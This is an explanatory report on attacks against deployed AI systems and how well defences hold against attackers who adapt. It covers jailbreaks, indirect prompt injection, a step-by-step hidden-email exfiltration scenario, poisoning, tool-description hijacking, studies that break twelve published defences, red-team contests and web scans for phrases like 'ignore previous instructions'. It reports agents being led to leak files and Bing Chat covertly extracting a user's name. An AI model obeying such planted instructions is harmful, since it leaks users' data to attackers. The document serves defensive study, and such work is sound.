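# Attackers, defenders and the timing of release in AI security

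## Who attacks deployed AI systems, and what are they after?

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with attempts to misuse AI systems, turn them against their users, copy them or put them out of action. It draws on an older field, adversarial machine learning, which studies how people can exploit the statistical way these systems learn from data. The early targets were mostly narrow programs that recognised images or flagged malicious software. Since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, companies have connected language models to search engines, mailboxes and programming tools, so a successful attack can now do much more than produce a wrong answer.

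Attackers and defenders adapt to each other, so a system that withstands every known attack on the day it goes public may fail against a new one a month later. Much therefore depends on when the developer (the organisation that builds the model) and the operator (the organisation or person that runs the system for users, which may be the same company) expose it to threat actors. A threat actor is anyone who attacks the system without permission.

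### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn input text into output text. The operator adds written instructions, usually called the system prompt, which describe the job and reach the model before anything the user types. The security engineer Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that safeguards take two main forms: training that makes the model refuse certain requests, and filters that check its input and output. Many of these filters are classifiers, separate models that judge whether text is harmful and block it if so. Data sources such as web search or a company's documents supply material that was not in the training data. Tools let the system act, for instance by reading a calendar or sending a message.

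An ordinary program, which Rescorla calls the wrapper, runs the tools for the model. It sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. If the task needs a tool, the model outputs specially formatted text that names it. The wrapper runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model as further input, without notifying the user, and the loop continues until the model produces a normal reply. A system that works this way is an agent. It also includes the usual software of an online service, such as login pages, databases and servers.

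Different companies may own these parts, and a fault in any one can compromise the whole system. Testing a model gives less assurance than testing a conventional program, which follows rules that somebody wrote. Nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to a new input, even one very close to its training examples.

### Kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard reference on this subject. It sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker controls. The four goals are making a system unavailable, making it work for the attacker, extracting private information, and getting round restrictions on its use. Some attackers can only send queries through a chat window, while others can alter a web page that the system will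 read, some of its training data, or its weights. On 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a draft successor focused on attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

A jailbreak is a way for a user to make a model produce output that its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character who never refuses. Others put the request into a form the model can process but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a language with few speakers. Vassilev and colleagues also describe automated versions, in which one model writes candidate prompts, the target answers them and a third model scores the answers. People use jailbreaks to get anything from pornography to phishing emails, malicious code or, most seriously, help with chemical and biological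 weapons. People who run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, hardly need jailbreaks. As Rescorla points out, they can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing, with minimal loss of ability.

In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the system against its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the text as data, which the database will then never execute. They can't do this with a language model, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next from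 all of it. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority.

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when users usually typed the overriding instructions themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive through outside content. They hid instructions in the invisible parts of a web page that Microsoft's Bing Chat, then running on GPT-4, could read from a browser sidebar. One set of instructions told Bing Chat to obtain the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't say how. Bing Chat made small talk about the user's job, asked about pen names, and eventually produced a link with a scrambled form of the name in its address,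 which would send the name to the attacker if clicked. At the time, Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed in a jailbreak, but it followed such text when it came from a web page.

These demonstrations showed that such attacks are possible, but they used early products and mock applications and came without success rates. An attack on a code-completion tool was much less effective inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues named fraudsters seeking login details, propagandists, and states trying to identify journalists or whistle-blowers as possible attackers. David C gives the more modest example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text instructing a screening system to approve it.

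Poisoning attacks corrupt a model's training data before a user types anything. Developers gather training text from across the web, and an attacker can plant material there, for example by buying web domains that a public dataset lists. The planted text may teach the model a trigger phrase that anyone who knows it can later use as a jailbreak. Rescorla cites an experiment in which 250 examples were enough for a successful attack. Russia has used its "Pravda" network of websites to push propaganda into training data. Some image creators use poisoning defensively, to make their pictures less useful to AI companies.

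Attackers can get the same kind of control more directly through add-ons. In April 2025 researchers at Invariant Labs built an add-on that offered a random fact of the day. Once installed, it changed the description that the model reads to learn what the tool does. The new description led the assistant to send the user's WhatsApp history to a number the attacker chose. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the user never had to approve the malicious tool, because the altered description hijacked a tool the user already trusted.

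Competitors may want a good model for less money. In distillation, they send many queries to a rival's model and train their own on the answers. OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of attempting this, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. DeepSeek's technical report on its R1 model describes no such training, though it acknowledges that some AI-generated text may have entered its data. Operators have trouble spotting distillation. Rescorla compares the roughly 3 million exchanges in the Moonshot case with the 2 billion queries a day that OpenAI reportedly served in 2025. The figures come from different companies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that copying could easily pass for ordinary use.

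An intruder who steals the weights from a developer's servers gets the model itself rather than an imitation. The thief can run it without filters and use it to find attacks that will also work on the original. States and well-funded competitors have the most to gain, since the most capable models need specialised hardware to run. Rescorla treats this theft as a conventional break-in, a risk for anything confidential kept on a machine connected to the internet.

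Many other attacks need no knowledge of AI either. Criminals attack an AI service's login pages, databases and third-party code just as they would a shop's or a bank's. The stored conversations are especially valuable to them because people tell chatbots about their health and finances. AI adds a further risk because some programs put a model's output straight into a web page or run it as a command without checking it, which lets anyone who can influence that output attack the program.

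### One email, step by step

Take an assistant that can read its user's email, open the user's files and send messages. A leak could run as follows.

1. The attacker sends the user an email. The visible part is dull, perhaps a query about an invoice. A further passage, in white letters on a white background, addresses any AI system that processes the message. It describes a kind of file and gives an address to send it to. The attacker has no access to the assistant and needs only the user's email address.
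2. The next morning the user asks the assistant to summarise the new mail.
3. The wrapper fetches the messages and adds them to the model's input, where they join the operator's instructions and the user's request in a single stream. White text is as legible to the model as black.
4. The model's next output is a request to open the private file. The assistant has permission to open files, so the wrapper opens it and returns the contents.
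5. The model then requests an outgoing message to the attacker's address with those contents in it. The wrapper sends it.
6. The model produces the summary. The user reads it and notices nothing wrong.

Every action used a permission that the user had granted, and nobody guessed a password. Greshake and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023. They used email in a mock application to demonstrate a message that spread itself. The assistant read the user's address book and forwarded the hidden instructions to the contacts, whose own assistants might do the same. Vassilev and colleagues include both the leak and the self-spreading message in their taxonomy. Developers now train models to disregard such instructions, which makes step 4 less likely but still possible.

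### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose the operator of that assistant adds a classifier to block emails that contain suspicious instructions. The operator has now committed to a defence, and attackers can study it. They send variants and keep the ones that get through. The operator may discover the problem only after some files have leaked. When the operator retrains the classifier, the attackers start testing the new version.

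Attackers gain a good deal from moving second, because they need only one way past an existing defence, while the operator has to prepare for attacks that nobody has devised yet. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) argues that attackers can probe constantly and, with enough attempts, are likely to evade even a highly accurate system. The paper is about malware and intrusion detectors, but the reasoning also applies to assistants. Attackers also learn from one another, since an input that deceives one model will often deceive others built for the same task. An attacker can therefore develop a jailbreak in private on an open-weight model, inspecting its weights, and then try it on a closed model whose operator saw none of the earlier failed attempts.

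Repairs to ordinary software often close a flaw for good, but repairs to a model rarely do. David C warns that a filter that blocks one phrase leaves endless ways to reword it, and Hoffman quotes two researchers who in 2017 likened the defences then in use to a game of "whack-a-mole". Good test results become outdated for the same reason. Vassilev and colleagues caution that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and that the assessment may change as soon as somebody develops a new attack.

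Defenders have some advantages in this cycle. An attacker who has to experiment on the live system leaves traces. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it. An operator that hosts its own model can also change the defences for every user at once. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot change the copies other people hold, so techniques discovered years later will work on models that once seemed safe.

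### Exposure and the release date

Exposure is how much harm attackers could do through a system's weaknesses, given how many people use it, what it may access and how long the weaknesses stay open. Very roughly, these factors multiply. Suppose the email assistant has a flaw that takes 20 days to find and repair. That makes 10,000 user-days of exposure in a trial with 500 users, and 100 million after a launch to 5 million users. Access matters as much as the number of users. If the assistant cannot send anything out, the same hidden instructions might distort a summary but could not send a file to a stranger. David C's rule of thumb is to assume that a successful injection is as bad as handing the attacker the assistant's tools directly.

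Most attacks on an AI system begin after its release, because outsiders cannot query it before then. Until that point, a flaw in its safeguards does little harm. Once it is released, attackers can study its defences and exploit any remaining weakness they find. Delaying release lets the developer fix flaws while few people depend on the system. It does not help with flaws that the developer's own testers would never find, some of which come to light only when many outsiders use the system.

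David C argues that prompt injection may cause a wave of attacks like the one SQL injection caused, if companies build generative AI into most applications without designing for the risk. Researchers described SQL injection, an attack on databases, in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches passed before better defaults made the problem rare. The parallel is a good argument for taking precautions before launch, but a weaker one for waiting until the problem goes away, because SQL injection had a complete fix and prompt injection has none.

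A release should therefore count as premature only if the system has known, serious weaknesses and launches without a defence that was available or within reach. Later discovery of a weakness that nobody had suspected does not make a release premature. Vulnerability to prompt injection is not enough either, because that standard would rule out every agent built on today's language models. The email assistant's release would be premature if its operator knew that hidden instructions could trigger outgoing messages and could have made the assistant ask the user before writing to an unfamiliar address, but launched it without that check.

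## How well do defences hold against attackers who adapt?

An operator who adds a defence before launch needs to know whether it will stop attackers who try to get round it. Most published tests do not measure this. In a static test, the tester runs a fixed list of known attacks with and without the defence and reports how far the attack success rate falls. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or revises the attack to beat the particular defence. One defence let through 2% of attacks in a static test and 96% after researchers adapted their attacks to it.

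### What a static test leaves out

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks that worked on some earlier model. The people who build defences know what is on the list, and some train their defences on the same examples, so a good score may mean only that the defence recognises old attacks. An attacker who gets a refusal will also reword the request, whereas the tester in a static test records the refusal and moves on to the next item.

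Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured how much the extra tries matter. They took 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and tried each one once on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then had another language model pursue the same 300 requests by writing its own prompts and revising them after reading the replies, with up to ten tries per request. On Qwen with no added defence, the attack success rate rose from 34.0% to 74.3%. The researchers then built a layered defence that marks the user's message as data, reminds the model of its safety rules, and has the model review its own answer. This cut the success rate in the single-try test to 9.7%, but the attacker with ten tries still succeeded on 45.0% of requests.

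The rise was between 8 and 40 percentage points across both models, with and without defences. On one model, the static test ranked two defences in the wrong order, so an operator who relied on it could have chosen the weaker one.

Surprisingly little of the rise came from studying the defence. The attacker's first attempts did about as well as the fixed list, and the gains came from later attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen with 100 of the goals, hiding the replies and telling the attacker only that each attempt had failed. The attacker still reached 70 goals without the layered defence and 41 with it.

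Agents show a similar pattern. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model can change its approach between rounds. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, it succeeded 0–1% of the time, so a tester who stopped there would have judged the agents nearly invulnerable.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "adaptive" for two different abilities. The first is knowing how the defence works and planning around it. The second is querying the system repeatedly and using the results to improve the attack, which requires no knowledge of the defence. A determined attacker will do both, so a convincing test has to allow for both.

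### Twelve defences, tested again

Computer-vision researchers faced this problem a decade ago. They had found that small changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and many proposed defences. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting such pictures. Teams led by Anish Athalye in 2018 and Florian Tramèr in 2020 broke more defences, often with variants of simple, well-known attacks.

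Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough test of language-model defences. The 14-person team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The researchers considered three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate how any change to the input affects the output. At the middle level, the attacker sees only the model's replies and the probabilities behind them. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished text, like an ordinary user. At all three levels, the researchers assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, following the convention in cryptography that a secure system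 must withstand an opponent who knows its design.

The attacks came from four families, all of which work by repeatedly proposing prompts, scoring the results, keeping the promising prompts and producing new versions of them.

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to calculate which changes in wording would help. They dominated research on images but are unreliable for text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount.
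- Reinforcement-learning attacks train a language model to write attacks and reward it for those that work.
- Search-based attacks work like selective breeding. A language model rewrites the best prompts so far, and the strongest versions survive to the next round.
- In human red-teaming, people look for weaknesses by hand. More than 500 took part in an online competition that the team organised.

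| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted from untrusted text | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The user's request appears again after the outside content | above 95% |
| RPO | An optimised passage in the prompt steers the model away from harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training against prompt injection | every case tried |
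| MetaSecAlign | Training against prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Classifier | above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | above 90% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test phrase | above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Second run with a dummy request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The first three defences in the table only change the prompt. Static attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time on AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from ETH Zurich that NIST has also used. The automated search succeeded against each more than 95% of the time, and the human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. A common trick was to present the malicious step as something the agent had to do before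 finishing the user's task. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, because the agent is already treating the malicious step as part of that request.

The next group of defences trains models on examples of attacks. It includes MetaSecAlign, the defence whose attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%, also on AgentDojo. The automated attacker often beat these models by imitating the format of the operator's instructions. Nasr and colleagues see a parallel with image classifiers, where training on a stock of old attacks also failed. Classifiers did gain some protection when new attacks were generated against the current version of the model at every training step, but only against the types of attack used.

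Classifiers did only slightly better. The team gave the attacker the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a real attacker might not have. A more basic problem is that many of the successful attacks read like routine office policy, with no sign of an attempt to override anything. A classifier strict enough to block them would also block a good deal of genuine office email. Adding more classifiers did not solve the problem.

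The last two defences depend on something the attacker does not know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret phrase to repeat while it reads the suspect text, and treats failure to repeat it as a sign of tampering. The attackers got round this by redefining the task instead of replacing it. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the outside content must have caused them. The search for injections succeeded 76% of the time without a description of this method. With one, it found injections that told the agent to behave harmlessly whenever it was only summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

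People were the most successful attackers. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the human participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans because it pools the efforts of hundreds of people. Still, the result is the opposite of what happened with images, where algorithms that needed little compute found attacks far more reliably than any person could. A developer who tests a language model only with automated tools will probably miss attacks that people would find.

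The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defences on different benchmarks. The team deliberately gave the attacker ample resources to learn whether each defence could fail, so the percentages also don't measure the resources an attack needs. They checked every success by hand, because the automated graders that usually score such tests are themselves models that an attack can fool.

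### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A small failure rate offers less protection than it seems to if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
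|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A defence that cuts an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1% means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to get the same result. Whether that matters depends on how much time and money each attempt takes.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no outcome affects the next one. In practice some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, which makes the formula too pessimistic. An average success rate of 1% across 100 scenarios could mean that attempts succeed 1% of the time in each scenario, or that they always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker would have succeeded in about 63 of them in the first case and one in the second.

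The experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues partly fits the second case. On the undefended Qwen model, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on at least 27% of the goals. Ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed on 96%, but the attacker reached 74.3%, so some goals must have been far more resistant than the average.

An attacker who learns how a defence works may fail 50 times and then succeed almost every time, as the search did once it had a description of MELON. Operators can lower an attacker's chances by closing an account after 20 suspicious requests, although the attacker may have other accounts.

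The outcomes of attempts on different victims are also correlated. If someone sends the same hidden instructions to 10,000 email assistants and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of victims is 100. But the assistants may all run on the same model, so the message might fail against nearly all of them or succeed against thousands. Even if the average success rate is low, a single good attack could therefore affect a large share of an operator's users at once.

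### Are newer systems harder to break?

One way to test defences against attackers who adapt is to hold a public red-teaming competition, where many people attack the same models under the same rules. In one of the largest, participants launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 leading models. They got every model to break its rules on most of the behaviours the organisers had listed, usually within 10 to 100 queries. Instructions hidden in data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed in directly.

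A later competition focused on indirect prompt injection and set a harder task. Participants had to make an agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. The 41 scenarios included ordinary tool use, programming and operating a computer. Gray Swan, the organiser, reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that participants made more than 272,000 attempts and that no model was immune. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped design the contest. NIST values such contests because participants invent new attacks instead of repeating known ones.

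No model has become immune, but some have become much harder to break. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with each new model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic disclosed in an earlier card that persistent attackers got past its defences more than half the time. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with its predecessor Opus 4.6 on a benchmark from Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.1% against Mythos Preview, and the newer model's rate stayed close to zero after 100 attempts.

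Results on a second Gray Swan benchmark, for indirect injection, also improved. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. (Fable and Mythos are versions of one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card.

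These are large improvements, but a low success rate over a few tries doesn't guarantee a low rate over many. Suppose that 2.0% is the share of scenarios that attackers beat within 15 tries. If all the scenarios were equally hard, each try would have a 0.13% chance of success, and 1,000 tries would beat about three-quarters of them. If a few scenarios were weak and the rest solid, extra tries would gain the attacker almost nothing. The near-zero result for Mythos Preview after 100 attempts fits the second case better. The perfect browser score is not conclusive, because even 129 scenarios without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

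The meaning of a success rate also depends on whether it is a share of scenarios or of individual attempts. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cited a success rate from the Fable 5 system card of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on programming tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If the 0.41% is a share of scenarios, almost all of them withstood every attempt, but if it is a share of attempts, an attacker could have beaten more than half the scenarios.

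Results also depend on how hard the attackers tried. Gray Swan built the first of these benchmarks from winning entries in the 1.8-million-attack competition, so a good score partly reflects resistance to old attacks. For other tests it uses Shade, an automated attacker trained on techniques from its competitions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan recorded 85 realistic sessions with programming and personal agents. It replayed each session up to a point where an outsider could plausibly have planted text, inserted an injection written by Shade, and checked whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. Gray Swan had trained this attacker against Claude models, so its injections may work less well against other models, and the report advises caution in comparing models.

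Other developers' figures are harder to compare with Anthropic's. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so its failure rate was almost 300 times higher for indirect injections. The security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one on which any attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them. If PromptArmor is right, Carbon can be broken despite a perfect score on every other known benchmark. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to describe a more careful way to compare them, using adaptive attacks and isolating one variable at a time.

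General ability does not seem to explain the progress. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios, in 41,824 attack runs, and found that greater capability did not by itself make a model more robust. A substantial share of the attacks worked, and the agents rarely refused outright. Safety classifiers built for chat also worked poorly on instructions buried in files and web pages. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's results if the improvement came from deliberate work on prompt injection. A developer that neglects that work should not expect a more capable model to be safer against prompt injection.

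A model can also get better at resisting injection and worse at resisting misuse, or the reverse. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic relies partly on classifiers to make up for this, and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of its cyber safeguards. That finding covers what testers had found by September, and people can discover bypasses later, as they did with Claude Fable 5.

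### When more training attacks give less protection

Developers harden agents partly by running an automated attacker against the model, collecting every injection that works, and training the model to ignore those injections. In some cases that He and colleagues studied, a larger collection did not produce a safer agent.

The researchers used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both of which train a language model to write injections. PISmith looked much stronger against Qwen3-4B, a small model. It broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection. They tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks, two of which kept rewriting their injections for about 250 attempts. At worst, attackers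 hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's injections in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

The result looks less dramatic when counted in tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the percentages stand for 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 15. He and colleagues repeated the comparison in three further set-ups, using another training method and another model, Llama-3.1-8B. The larger collection did worse in two of them and better in one, but never by more than two tasks. Training on more attacks did not make an agent weaker than no training at all. The researchers had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them when the model was unprotected. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection does not guarantee a safer agent,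 though it only weakly supports the claim that larger collections usually make agents less safe.

He and colleagues offer a better-supported explanation. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it earns a reward each time it repeats the trick on another task. Both tools also reward variety, but they measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To compare methods rather than wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, and reduced the descriptions to a small set of basic strategies. Then they rated, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained a separate set of attacks. The score for RL-Hammer's strategies levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B. PISmith's score stopped improving after the first two rounds, so thousands of later injections added almost nothing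 new.

Their own tool, PIPETTE, gives a larger reward for a working attack that known strategies do not explain, and its collection of attacks reached about 0.60. Agents trained on that collection, using a method that also rewards them for finishing the user's task, resisted nearly all static attacks, but attackers that kept rewriting their injections still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 tasks. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another automated attacker, also reports variety of technique as a result, whereas most earlier tools aimed only for a high success rate with few queries. When a vendor advertises training on thousands of successful attacks, a buyer should ask how many different techniques they contain.

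Training can also make an agent less useful. Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B finished 40% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. After He and colleagues trained it to copy recorded examples of good behaviour, it resisted attacks better than after reinforcement learning but finished only about 16%. Agents trained this way may learn to stop whenever they read anything that sounds like an order, which blocks the attack but also leaves the user's task unfinished. PIPETTE avoided this loss of usefulness on Qwen3-4B, which finished 62% of tasks before training and 65% after.

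### What a beatable defence is worth

Many defenders would reply that Nasr and colleagues set too high a standard. Few attackers have a research team's skill and computing power, and a defence that stops the rest prevents real harm. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They recommend detectors as a useful but limited component, since these are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues designed their layered defence to make attacks require more resources and did not expect it to prevent them all.

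The layered defence prevented about 70% of successful attacks on Qwen when the attacker used a single prompt from the fixed list, and about 40% when the attacker had ten tries. It therefore works best against people who give up early, who may well be the majority.

However, an attacker can automate ten attempts, or a thousand, with little computing power. The attacker in that experiment was a freely available model that ran alongside its target on a single consumer graphics card. Repeated attempts become harder if the operator limits the number of requests, watches for repeated failures or closes accounts. Such measures keep k in the formula small, and they provide much of the value of a defence that attackers can eventually beat. These measures are less effective against prompt injection, because an attacker can open an account, practise on a private copy of the assistant and send the victim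 only the version that works.

Only the person who discovers an attack has to put in the effort of finding it. Others can then copy it, and it may also work on other systems. In the competition with 1.8 million attacks, injections written for OpenAI's o3 succeeded 56% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B, a model from another developer. A defence may keep unskilled attackers out for months, but only until somebody posts a working method. Bayoumi and colleagues release their 664 successful attacks only to researchers who ask for them.

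Defences can also make models refuse harmless requests. With the layered defence, Qwen refused 19.6% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 9.6%, and Llama refused 25.6%, up from 8.0%. Bayoumi and colleagues first tried to spare ordinary users by applying the defence only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. But the classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of all successful attacks, so the researchers went back to protecting every request. Anthropic faced a similar choice with Opus 5.5, and for now has set its cyber classifiers to block more than necessary while it works on reducing false alarms.

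The value of a beatable defence depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. A filter that stops nine injections in ten may be enough for an assistant that can only summarise email, but not for one that can also send files or make payments, because an attacker who can retry will get through. This is the main argument for designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do, although researchers have so far tested those designs mostly against static attacks too.

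## How often are AI systems attacked in practice, and by whom?

A defence that stops only unskilled attackers may be enough if few skilled ones try. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often people attack AI systems, and the published numbers measure different things. Researchers publish attacks they have made work, web scans and security products count attempts, and incident reports describe losses. Together, these sources suggest that attempts are widespread but mostly crude, and many come from website owners and marketers. The largest cryptocurrency theft on record involved a hijacked AI tool, but the thieves relied mostly on older methods.

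### Four demonstrations in ten days

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. Adversa AI, a security company, says the attacks involved Anthropic's browser assistant Claude for Chrome, the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services, the memory that agents keep between sessions, and browser extensions.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the first attack worked. Claude for Chrome starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that a person had made the click. Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could fake a click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The flaw was in the ordinary program around the model, so the attack did not have to deceive the model.

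The Hacker News (2026) inspected the current version of the assistant and confirmed the flaw. Anthropic had limited other extensions to a fixed set of tasks in May, after an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed. Fake clicks still worked eight versions later, and Anthropic had not released a patch by 14 July. In the default mode, users still had to approve the task, but those who had switched on "Act without asking" got no warning.

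Demonstrations like this show operators what to repair, but not how likely an attack is. Manifold's attack works only if the user has already installed a malicious extension with access to Claude's website. Nobody knows how many people have one, or whether any criminal has tried the attack. A controlled test in which a single calendar invitation made Perplexity's Comet browser hand over a user's saved passwords has the same limitation.

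### Instructions planted on the web

The public web is the easiest place to look for real attempts because anyone can search it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions" and removed tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

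Site operators had planted 81% of these instructions themselves. Most of the rest came from people who post material such as job advertisements on someone else's platform, and only 2% came from visitors' comments. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two catalogues of internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387. The researchers sorted the instructions by apparent purpose, and some fit more than one category.

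| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override earlier instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

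Only 13 instructions, fewer than one in a thousand, tried to steal anything, and nine of those only asked the model to reveal its system prompt. A site owner who tells an AI crawler not to copy personal data is hardly an attacker in the usual sense. Even the disruptive instructions look more like protest than crime. The most common wording, found 3,504 times, was an instruction to return random numbers. But some job applicants do hide text in their CVs, and 48 instructions promoted a candidate to hiring software.

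Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked, using 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. These rates are far below those of the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, presumably because most site owners copy a stock phrase and never check whether it works. 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions.

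The scan would miss the attacks a skilled attacker is likely to use. It searches for stock phrases, so it would not catch injections worded like routine office policy, as many of Nasr and colleagues' were. Common Crawl also contains no private email or shared company documents, which are more promising places to attack an assistant that handles somebody's files.

Google ran a similar search on several monthly editions of the archive, each with 2–3 billion pages, and checked the matches with its Gemini model and then with human reviewers. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that most of the genuine matches were pranks, attempts to improve a site's ranking, guidance for AI summaries, or efforts to keep AI agents away. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to succeed. It found few attempts at data theft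 and no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

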